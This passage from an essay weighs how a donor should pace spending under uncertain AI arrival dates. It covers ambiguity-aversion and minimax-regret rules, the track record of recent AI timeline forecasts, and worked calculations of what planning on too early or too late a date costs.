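In the original case, the donor's forecast gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. With θ = 20, the best plan is the one for a forecast of about 48%, 35% and 17%. The donor starts by spending 21 units a year instead of 15.3, so this rule also speeds up spending.

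Lifland's allowance for unknown flaws made his forecast later, while these rules make a donor act as if AI will come sooner. The two adjustments are compatible because Lifland was asking which errors are likely, while a cautious donor asks which would do the most damage. A donor could start from his later forecast and still spend somewhat faster than that forecast alone would justify.

*Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) describes a decision-maker who has several models and fears that all of them are wrong. This is probably the closest match to a donor reading timeline forecasts, but using the approach requires choosing both a set of models and a penalty.

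### Bayesian objections

Bayesians think a rational person has a single set of probabilities, however vague the evidence, and updates it as facts come in. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues from this position that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main evidence is what happens when people learn something partway through. Someone who prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" draws a ball and hears that it isn't yellow. The choice is now between red and black, and they would rather have black. A person who sees this reversal coming may prefer not to hear the news. To avoid the reversal, they may have to let their choice depend on money they have already spent, even when it no longer affects the outcome. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people learn to avoid unknown odds in situations where an opponent could have rigged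 them, and then do the same where nobody could.

Learning matters a great deal to a donor who revises the plan every few months. In the two-forecast example, three years without AI should make the donor doubt the fast forecast. A Bayesian who started at even odds would then give it a 31% probability. A maxmin donor who keeps both forecasts in the set still plans on the fast one alone until it is ruled out completely. The smooth rule handles learning better because the donor can update μ, although Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections apply to it as well.

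The economist Klaus Nehring replied that the debate tends to confuse ambiguity, a state of belief without firm probabilities, with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of that state. Showing that this dislike leads to odd behaviour doesn't supply the missing probabilities. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys several ways to represent beliefs that don't fit into one distribution. In *Rejoinder* (2009), the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this, accepting that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

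The Bayesian donor still has to choose weights for the forecasters, which is difficult. Under the other rules, the donor faces a similar difficulty in choosing a set of forecasts, an α or a θ. Weights are at least easier to discuss, and the donor can change them when a forecaster turns out to be wrong.

### Minimising regret

A more practical response to doubtful probabilities is to choose plans that work tolerably well whichever forecast is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to favour investments that are useful across scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research, though it warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if AI comes very soon. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord describes a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years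 or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, turns this idea into a rule. If G(f, t) is the good that plan f does when AI arrives at date t, and G*(t) is the most that any plan could have done, the donor chooses the plan with the smallest value of

max over t of { G*(t) − G(f, t) }

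No probabilities appear in the formula. The table gives the regret of each plan in the case with three dates.

| Plan | AI after 3 years | AI after 8 years | AI after 20 years | Largest regret | Largest share of the best outcome lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on 3 years | 0 | 11.0 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 61% |
| Built on 8 years | 6.7 | 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 39% |
| Built on 20 years | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0 | 10.6 | 61% |
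| Built on the distribution | 5.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 32% |

Among the single-date plans, the twenty-year plan does best if the donor measures regret in units of good lost, but the eight-year plan does best if the donor measures it as a share of the best outcome. A late arrival allows much more good in total, so mistakes about it look larger in units. The plan built on the distribution does best on both measures, even though the donor designed it to maximise the average rather than limit regret.

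A schedule designed to limit regret does slightly better still. It spends 17.8 units a year for three years, 4.8 for the next five and 1.9 for the last twelve, and is 4.7 units short of the best outcome at every date. On the original forecast, its expected score is 25.3, compared with 25.6 for the best plan, so limiting regret reduces the expected score by about 1%. A Bayesian with probabilities of roughly 48%, 20% and 32% would choose exactly the same plan, so a donor who follows it is acting as if they held those probabilities, even if they never specified any.

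If the donor limits the share lost instead, the best schedule starts at 22.7 units a year and never loses more than 17%. The choice of measure changes early spending by more than a quarter, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either measure.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret out of their critique, but Ord lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes people make about timelines. He is mostly worried about the feeling of having wasted years on a project, while minimax regret counts only the good left undone. Both can still lead to the same error. A donor using minimax regret to choose between an immediate project and Ord's five-year book would fund the book only if it were more than twice as good, whatever the forecast. On Ord's forecast, the book needs to be only 1.25 times as good, so the donor would turn down some worthwhile books.

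The rule is also very sensitive to dates that the donor considers unlikely. Suppose the donor adds arrival after sixty years to the list. The plan built on the distribution has nothing left after year twenty, so its largest regret jumps from 5.6 units to 37.9, and the plan built on twenty years now does better, with a largest regret of 32.7. If regret is measured as the share lost, the plan built on the distribution still does better, with a largest loss of 49% against 61%. Both results are the same whether the chance of waiting sixty years is one in three or one in a million, so the donor needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to decide which dates belong on the list.

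## How wrong timeline forecasts have been

Donors can judge how far to trust an AI timeline forecast by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. If forecasters usually expect AI too late, donors should move the forecast dates earlier, and if they usually expect it too early, later. If the errors go both ways, it is enough to use a wider distribution of dates.

### Eighteen months of scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with AI's actual progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off, and both groups underestimated progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised in six months took six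 to eighteen.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, forecasters and others whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with checkable answers, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, even though his forecasts had been more optimistic than most.

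Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

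He gives two reasons for his misses. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. The second is that he had misread benchmark scores. On the curve they tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 12% four years later, while doubling it each year gives 64%.

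The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions with million-dollar prizes. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

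The LEAP experts look better only if timing is ignored, and a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can hide a timing error of more than a decade. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The event happened, so the forecast was on the right side of 50%, but it happened about a year after the panel answered. If the yearly chance was constant, 60% over fifteen years implies about 6% a year, or roughly a 7% chance of success that soon.

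People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 of them, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 62% on a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the result was 82%, and 88% on a test of fixing real software problems, where the result was 81%. They expected three leading companies to bring in $16 billion of revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

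Forecasters who expected advanced AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the gap could easily be chance. So accuracy in predicting next year's benchmark results is little help in choosing between a forecaster who says 2030 and one who says 2050. They may agree about the benchmarks but disagree about what high AI scores mean for the rest of the economy.

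### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes the history of its own forecasts. These are the medians of its two main forecasters for AGI, by which they mean top-expert-dominating AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
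| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. For instance, the AI Futures Project infers Kokotajlo's 2070 forecast from a 30% chance by 2040 that he entered on Metaculus. The general movement is still clear enough. Before 2025, both men's forecasts moved decades earlier. During 2025 they moved several years later, and then they moved earlier again.

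Newspapers made the 2025 revision look bigger than it was. Several compared the title year of *AI 2027*, which was a mode, with a new median or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that 2027 was near Kokotajlo's median when they started writing the scenario. The median had moved slightly later by publication, but changing the dates in the story would have been a lot of work.

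The reasons for each revision matter more to a donor than its size. The December 2025 revision, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, came largely from changes to the model. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The milestone also changed slightly. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) was about a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The new model's automated coder is a somewhat easier target, so the delay might be slightly longer if both forecasts used the same milestone.

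The forecasters had never fully believed the old model, so their own forecasts changed less than the model's did. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, while the model's was December 2028. At the start of 2026, his median for the automated coder was early 2032.

The next revision, in April 2026, was based on both new data and judgement. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the AI Futures Project, newly tested models had continued a fast trend and METR had updated its test. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the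 horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. METR's 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours that spring. With 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching a three-year horizon takes 12 doublings, and reaching a one-year horizon takes 10.4. The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's actual model uses a steepening curve, so its dates are earlier than these. But about a quarter of the revision seems to have come from lowering the requirement.

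In August his median for the same milestone moved another seven months earlier, to November 2027. Lifland and colleagues had added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They had also switched to assuming that nobody slows AI down, which makes the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for delays.

The forecasters revised their forecasts in November, mostly because of new evidence, and all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone than the automated coder, so the November date should not be added to the series of automated coder forecasts.

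### The report behind the November revision

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the METR study that prompted the change. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index that combines many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. METR estimates the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

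METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The speed-up of 1.7 that was unexpected under the AI Futures Project's model comes from taking 80% of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72, and adding it to the normal pace of 1. The speed-up due to AI would be 1.45 if AI's share were half, or 1.4 if the share were 80% but the overall pace were 1.5. METR concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence.

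The largest revision of 2026 depends on a guess, an estimate with a wide interval, and evidence that outsiders can't check, but it could still be right. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks some people are overreacting, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He complains that the forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration.

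The scores for the *AI 2027* scenario changed in a similar way. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70 to 90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. That was a good criticism at the time, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that this speed-up, one of the measures that had lagged furthest, was five months ahead of the scenario.

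The forecast's accuracy also depends on which version is scored. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had originally published, which contained an error. A critic and a defender of the forecast could therefore each have cited an accurate figure.

### The expert panel's 2050

The LEAP panel expects AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does. In a survey from April and May 2026, its median expert expected AGI in 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

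The 2050 figure is conditional. The institute asked for the chance that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and then for the year if that happens. The median answers were an 80% chance that it happens and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 50% by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. A donor who read 2050 as an ordinary median would therefore plan for a date about seven years earlier than the panel's forecast implies. These overall figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as if one person had given them all.

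Some of the gap between 2050 and 2027 comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company long before anyone sells an affordable system that beats accountants, lawyers and architects at their own jobs. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematics results and METR's report. But the definitions probably don't account for all 23 years, since most of the panel expects events to move more slowly than the AI Futures Project does.

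The panel's short-range forecasts from the same survey soon looked too low. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Panellists have revised their long-range views slowly by comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average rating from experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Revisions this small are reasonable only for someone who thinks benchmark results are weak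 evidence of AI's effect on the wider world.

### How the wording of a question changes the date

LEAP's early results also show how easily readers can mistake what a survey measures. One question described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) criticised the institute for reporting the answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while believing it has no chance. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI is easier to interpret, because it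 asks for the chance that a majority of the panel will reach a particular verdict.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is the clearest case of a question's wording changing the forecast date. The median forecast was 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the 69-year gap is hard to explain by anything the respondents knew about technology. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 1,714. Surveying another thousand would have made each median more precise but wouldn't have shown which one to believe.

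Superforecasters' dates for AGI have also moved a lot. The same source mentions an earlier panel of 43 who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, whereas the LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a 40% chance by 2047. The panels and definitions differ, but forecasters outside the AI field now clearly expect AGI sooner.

### Older predictions

The best-known old predictions gave dates that were much too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still can't do this, four decades after that deadline.

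These examples are famous partly because they failed so badly, which makes them a poor sample of what researchers of the time believed. More recent forecasts have missed in both directions, sometimes within one document. In 2021 Kokotajlo described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges most of it right, but he expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years after it did, and American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, two years after they began. The rise in AI propaganda that he predicted hadn't appeared.

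It helps to put such errors in the same unit, the time until the event:

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon, 1958: computer chess champion | 10 years | 39 years |
| AI researchers, December 2024: famous maths problem | about 29 years | 21 months |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: AI company worth $500 billion | 2 months | 6 months |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on a software benchmark | about 3 months | over 8 months |
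| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | 16 months | under 5 months |

Errors of a factor of three or more are common in these rows, in both directions. The rows aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate an average error. But they make it hard to defend a distribution that allows the wait to be at most 20 or 30% longer or shorter than the median.

### Whether the errors lean one way

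Over the past 18 months, most forecasts of AI capabilities underestimated the pace of progress. This is an unreliable reason for a donor to move all predicted arrival dates earlier, because the same reasoning would have led the donor to move them later in mid-2025.

Forecasters shortened their timelines in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Wiblin (2026) recounts that opinion swung back in the second half of the year, to dates even later than before those models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those who changed their forecasts, had thought that by August AI might manage tasks that take a person eight hours, at a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days. That was faster than the historical 210 days but well short of the jump he had considered possible,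 so he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028.

METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, two months after Greenblatt's post. In November, Lifland's median for AGI was back at 2035, where it had been in mid-2024. Anyone who had concluded in the autumn of 2025 that forecasts tend to be too early would have moved their own dates later just as progress was speeding up. Greenblatt's revision was a sensible response to what he had seen, which is why a series of errors in one direction is weak evidence about the direction of the next error.

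The questions that forecasters can score quickly are also unrepresentative. Most concern tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on those. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's test, but it was about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the horizon was a half or a third as long as on METR's test. A record made up mostly of checkable tasks will therefore make forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress, even if they were about right on the messier work that transformative AI also requires.

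AI revenue partly answers this objection, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them, not for benchmark scores. Revenue also grew faster than nearly everyone expected. But it can grow quickly while AI remains a tool that people supervise, so it doesn't show when AI will be able to work without supervision.

On balance, the record supports putting more probability on the next few years than the LEAP panel did in the spring. But it isn't enough to justify moving a whole distribution earlier by a fixed number of years, because nobody has scored a forecast of transformative AI's arrival and found it too late.

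### Forecasters who learn from each other

Several forecasters moving in the same direction do not each provide separate evidence if they influence one another, as has happened at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing had convinced him. He gave a median of late 2029 that August after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland thinks he moved his own median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for the coding speed-up, from August 2026, partly reflected what Lifland and Greenblatt thought.

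Learning from well-informed colleagues is reasonable, and probably makes each forecast better. It also makes their errors correlated. If n forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two. The six people who signed the November forecast would be worth 1.7, and their errors are probably more closely correlated than that.

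In November the team extrapolated from several starting points, including the recent pace of progress, employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and the share of research tasks that AI now does. These gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Runs of the team's own model that matched the new estimate of AI's speed-up had a median date of February 2027. The methods differ, but they all draw heavily on information about one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its progress is unusual, most of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

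A large panel can also be wrong. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's answers. Neither half captures an error shared by the whole panel. On the Millennium Prize question, the experts could have disagreed widely and still all have forecast slower progress than occurred. Bond yields are too hard to interpret to serve as an outside check, even though they come from a different group of people.

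### Scoring a date before it arrives

A donor can start scoring forecasts of AI's arrival before it arrives, but the evidence builds up slowly. Each year without AI favours whoever gave that outcome the higher probability. In forecasts from the same month in early 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 28% chance of arrival by early 2029, and Ord gave about 10%. Ignoring the small difference in their milestones, a donor who starts with equal trust in both should give Kokotajlo a weight of 74% if AI has arrived by then. If it hasn't, the weights barely move from 50%, to 44% for Kokotajlo and 56% for Ord. Even seven years without AI, to early 2033, would raise Ord's weight only to about 65%.

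Nearer milestones would test timeline forecasts sooner, provided that forecasters say beforehand how each result would change their final date. LEAP's experts gave even odds that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 could state now how much that date would move if AI reached this milestone in early 2027. If it wouldn't move, the benchmark can't test the forecast, and the expert should name a measure that can. Suitable measures might be the share of a company's research that AI completes without help, or AI's success rate on randomly chosen internal tasks.

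Anthropic has predicted powerful AI, roughly a system as able as a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, by early 2027, so this company forecast will soon be tested too. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made the prediction precise enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance. His forecast will look very bad if the prediction comes true, but we will learn much less about his timelines if it fails, because almost everyone outside the company also expected that.

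The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be hard to score, because companies are unlikely to fire all their human researchers to test whether an AI meets the definition. An independent group with access to the leading companies would have to judge, using criteria fixed in advance. Its verdict would also be weak evidence about whether 60% or 45% was the better estimate, since either outcome would be fairly likely under both.

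Revisions can be tested without waiting for any verdict. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't expect to revise in a particular direction, because anyone who foresaw the revision should have made it already. There is a limit on how much their probabilities should swing, too. If p₀ is the first probability they give to an event and Δp is each later change, then over the whole period until the answer is known

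E[Σ(Δp)²] = p₀·(1 − p₀)

For an event that starts at 50%, the squared changes in a forecast should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and back to 80% has already reached 0.41. That could be bad luck on one question, but if the same person's totals are too high across dozens of questions, they are overreacting to news. If the totals are too low, they are reacting too little.

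The check requires each forecaster's probabilities for the same event, with the same definition, at every revision. The AI Futures Project comes closest to this, but it has changed its coding milestone, its model and its assumption about slowdowns since April 2025. It also told a reader that another year of data should narrow its forecast on average, but could widen it if progress turned out slow, because the remaining probability would then spread over many more years.

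## What a wrong timeline costs

Donors who spend fast and donors who save disagree about whether it is worse to give too early or too late. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. Its author is confident that donors should give early but less sure how large the two harms are. Savers reply that a donor can still give money they have held too long, but can't get back money they gave too soon.

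*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, sets out the case for and against early government preparation for transformative AI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the technical staff and testing capacity built up in the 2020s will still be useful. But early preparation takes money from present problems, and badly designed early rules favour large companies that can afford to comply. RAND also warns that the argument for preparing early can justify almost any amount of precaution. A donor with a fixed fund can at least calculate the cost of each mistake.

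### Cook's comparison

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the Center on Long-Term Risk model to compare two forecasts of AGI. One has a median of 2027, with half its probability between 2025 and 2030. The other, from Metaculus, has a median of 2039, with half its probability between 2030 and 2060. Cook finds the best spending schedule for each forecast, then scores both schedules under both forecasts by the discounted chance that AGI goes well, assuming medium difficulty.

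| Forecast that is right | Score of its own schedule | Score of the other schedule | Gain from correcting the mistake | Share lost by the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2027 | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% | 16% |
| Median 2039 | 0.172 | 0.127 | 35% | 26% |

In Cook's model, expecting AI too early is the worse mistake, but the post's summary almost certainly swaps the two results. It gives a 40% gain for a funder who moves from the later forecast to the earlier one, and 20% for the opposite move. The detailed scores show 20% and 35%, which match Cook's analysis that someone wrongly confident in short timelines has more to gain. His second model, in which a community builds up skills, people and trust and then uses them up on urgent work, shows the same pattern, with gains of 18% and 45%.

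The difference is largest when making AGI go well is hard and smallest when it is easy, probably because an easy problem turns out fine on almost any schedule. Changing one's confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points has little or no effect on the score.

Cook was less confident in these results than in his earlier spending rates, and expected the gains to be smaller if the inputs were uncertain. The comparison also assumes that the funder starts from a schedule ideal for one of the forecasts. In 2022 funders were spending less than was ideal under either forecast, so spending more made sense whichever was right. For the same reason, he thought a funder who came to expect short timelines would probably gain more than in the model.

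### The same mistake with a simple fund

The Center on Long-Term Risk model has around 40 inputs, which makes it hard to see where the difference comes from. The fund of 100 units, again with square-root returns and no investment growth, is easier to follow. The early forecast is the fast one from the maxmin example, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for AI arriving after 3, 8 or 20 years. The middle forecast is the original one, with 30%, 40% and 30%, and the late forecast is the slow one, with 10%, 30% and 60%.

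| Plan built on | Yearly gift, first three years | Good if the early forecast is right | Good if the late forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 25.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 (17% lost) |
| Middle forecast | 15.3 | 18.6 (6% lost) | 32.5 (4% lost) |
| Late forecast | 8.8 | 16.4 (17% lost) | 33.7 |

Using either extreme forecast when the other is right loses the same 17%, for a geometric reason. Let y(t) be the square root of the amount spent in year t, which is the good done that year if AI hasn't arrived. The donor spends exactly 100 units, so the squares of all the y(t) add up to 100, and each plan is a vector of length 10 with one dimension for each year. Its expected good is the sum of S(t)·y(t), where S is the true survival curve. That sum equals 10 times the length of S times the cosine of the angle between the plan and S.

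The best plan points in the same direction as S, so its cosine is 1. A plan built on another forecast, with survival curve Q, points in the direction of Q. The share lost is

1 − cos θ = 1 − Σ S·Q / (√ΣS² · √ΣQ²)

where θ is the angle between the two survival curves. Exchanging S and Q doesn't change the angle, so the loss is the same in both directions. For the early and late forecasts, the sum of S·Q is 3 + 5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 5.52. The curves have lengths of 1.98 and 3.37, so the cosine is 0.83 and the angle is about 34 degrees.

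For small angles, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, so halving the angle cuts the loss to about a quarter. The middle forecast is 20 degrees from the early one and 15 from the late one, so a plan based on it loses little if either of those proves right. The same relationship helps explain why small changes in confidence hardly mattered in Cook's model. A donor who goes from 50% to 60% confidence in the early forecast should raise the first gift from 15.2 units to 17.0, but loses only 0.2% of the good by keeping it at 15.2.

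Large errors are worse than they look because the good done grows with the square root of the fund. Losing 17% of that good is equivalent to losing 32 of the fund's 100 units before starting.

### What makes one mistake worse

The two mistakes lose equal percentages but different amounts. Planning on the late forecast when the early one is right loses 3.4 units of good, while the opposite mistake loses 5.8, because a late arrival allows more good in total. A donor choosing between the two extreme plans should choose the early one only if the early forecast has at least a 63% chance of being right. This result favors saving, but it assumes a unit of good is worth the same in both cases. If good done in the early case is worth more than 1.7 times as much, as it would be with Levin's leverage factor of three, wrongly planning on the late forecast becomes the worse mistake.

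Investment returns also help the savers. With 5% growth and gifts at the start of each year, each mistake loses 20% of the best result. The percentages stay equal because growth stretches both survival curves in the same way, but the amounts lost are now 4.3 units for planning for too late a date and 8.3 for planning for too early a date. At 20% growth, the starting rate in Cook's model, the losses are 5.9 and 18.9 units.

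If returns to spending diminish slowly, the fast spenders have the better case. At η = 0.9, planning for too late a date loses 18%, while planning for too early a date loses only 5%. Even under the late forecast, the best plan is to spend 62 units in the first three years, so a donor who spends nearly everything in that time isn't far from it. At η = 0.3, the two mistakes lose about the same amount, 9% and 10%.

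The calculations so far treat money left over when AI arrives as worthless. If the early forecast is right, the late plan leaves an average of 56 units unspent, compared with 15 under the early plan. If each leftover unit does half as much good as the last unit the late plan gives in its first year, the late plan does as well as the early one even when the early forecast is right. MacAskill and his critics disagree about whether money will keep that much value.

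The value of leftover money may depend on what the donor did earlier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) presents a model in which leftover money is useful only if humanity survives, so a donor who held back too much would have the most money left in the cases where it is useless.

Organisations can also use only so much money at once. Suppose the donor's grantees can use 12 units a year and waste the rest. The early plan gives them 25.5 units in each of the first three years, so they waste more than half of it. Even if the early forecast is right, the early plan scores 15.0, worse than the late plan's 16.4. If the late forecast is right, it scores 31% below the best result.

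A donor who notices the limit can keep the excess for later years. Planning too early then loses only 7%, and planning too late 9%. A limit of this kind is a reason not to give money away faster than people can use it, which is mainly a problem for large funders. The limit is also a problem for savers who hope to spend a huge fund within a short transition, unless AI workers remove it, as Forethought's MacAskill expects. If organisations grow only when somebody funds them, the limit will rise only if donors give early.

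Donors can recover neither a grant nor a wasted year, so irreversibility alone isn't a strong reason to hold on to money. In the simple case, a donor who discovers the right forecast after three years without AI, and then replans, loses 13.5%, whether they had expected AI too early or too late. If they discover it after one year, they lose 2.6%. The loss therefore depends on how soon the mistake is discovered. Fast progress can produce sudden evidence, such as METR's November report, while slow progress mostly shows up as years in which nothing decisive happens. This difference favours keeping some money back, but only if the evidence of fast progress comes well before AI does.

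Early work can also go out of date. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. His decay rate of 3% a year matches the optimistic end of that range. If the donor's work instead loses a tenth of its value each year, the early plan does 29% less good than the late one when the late forecast is right, and the late plan does 19% less good than the early one when the early forecast is right. The larger loss from wrongly choosing the early plan is another reason to save.

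A threshold for success can favour either side. Suppose AI goes well only if the donor has done a certain amount of good by the time it arrives, so partial progress is useless. The table gives each plan's chance of success.

| Good needed | Early plan, early forecast right | Early plan, late forecast right | Late plan, early forecast right | Late plan, late forecast right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 100% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
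| 35 units | 0% | 0% | 10% | 60% |

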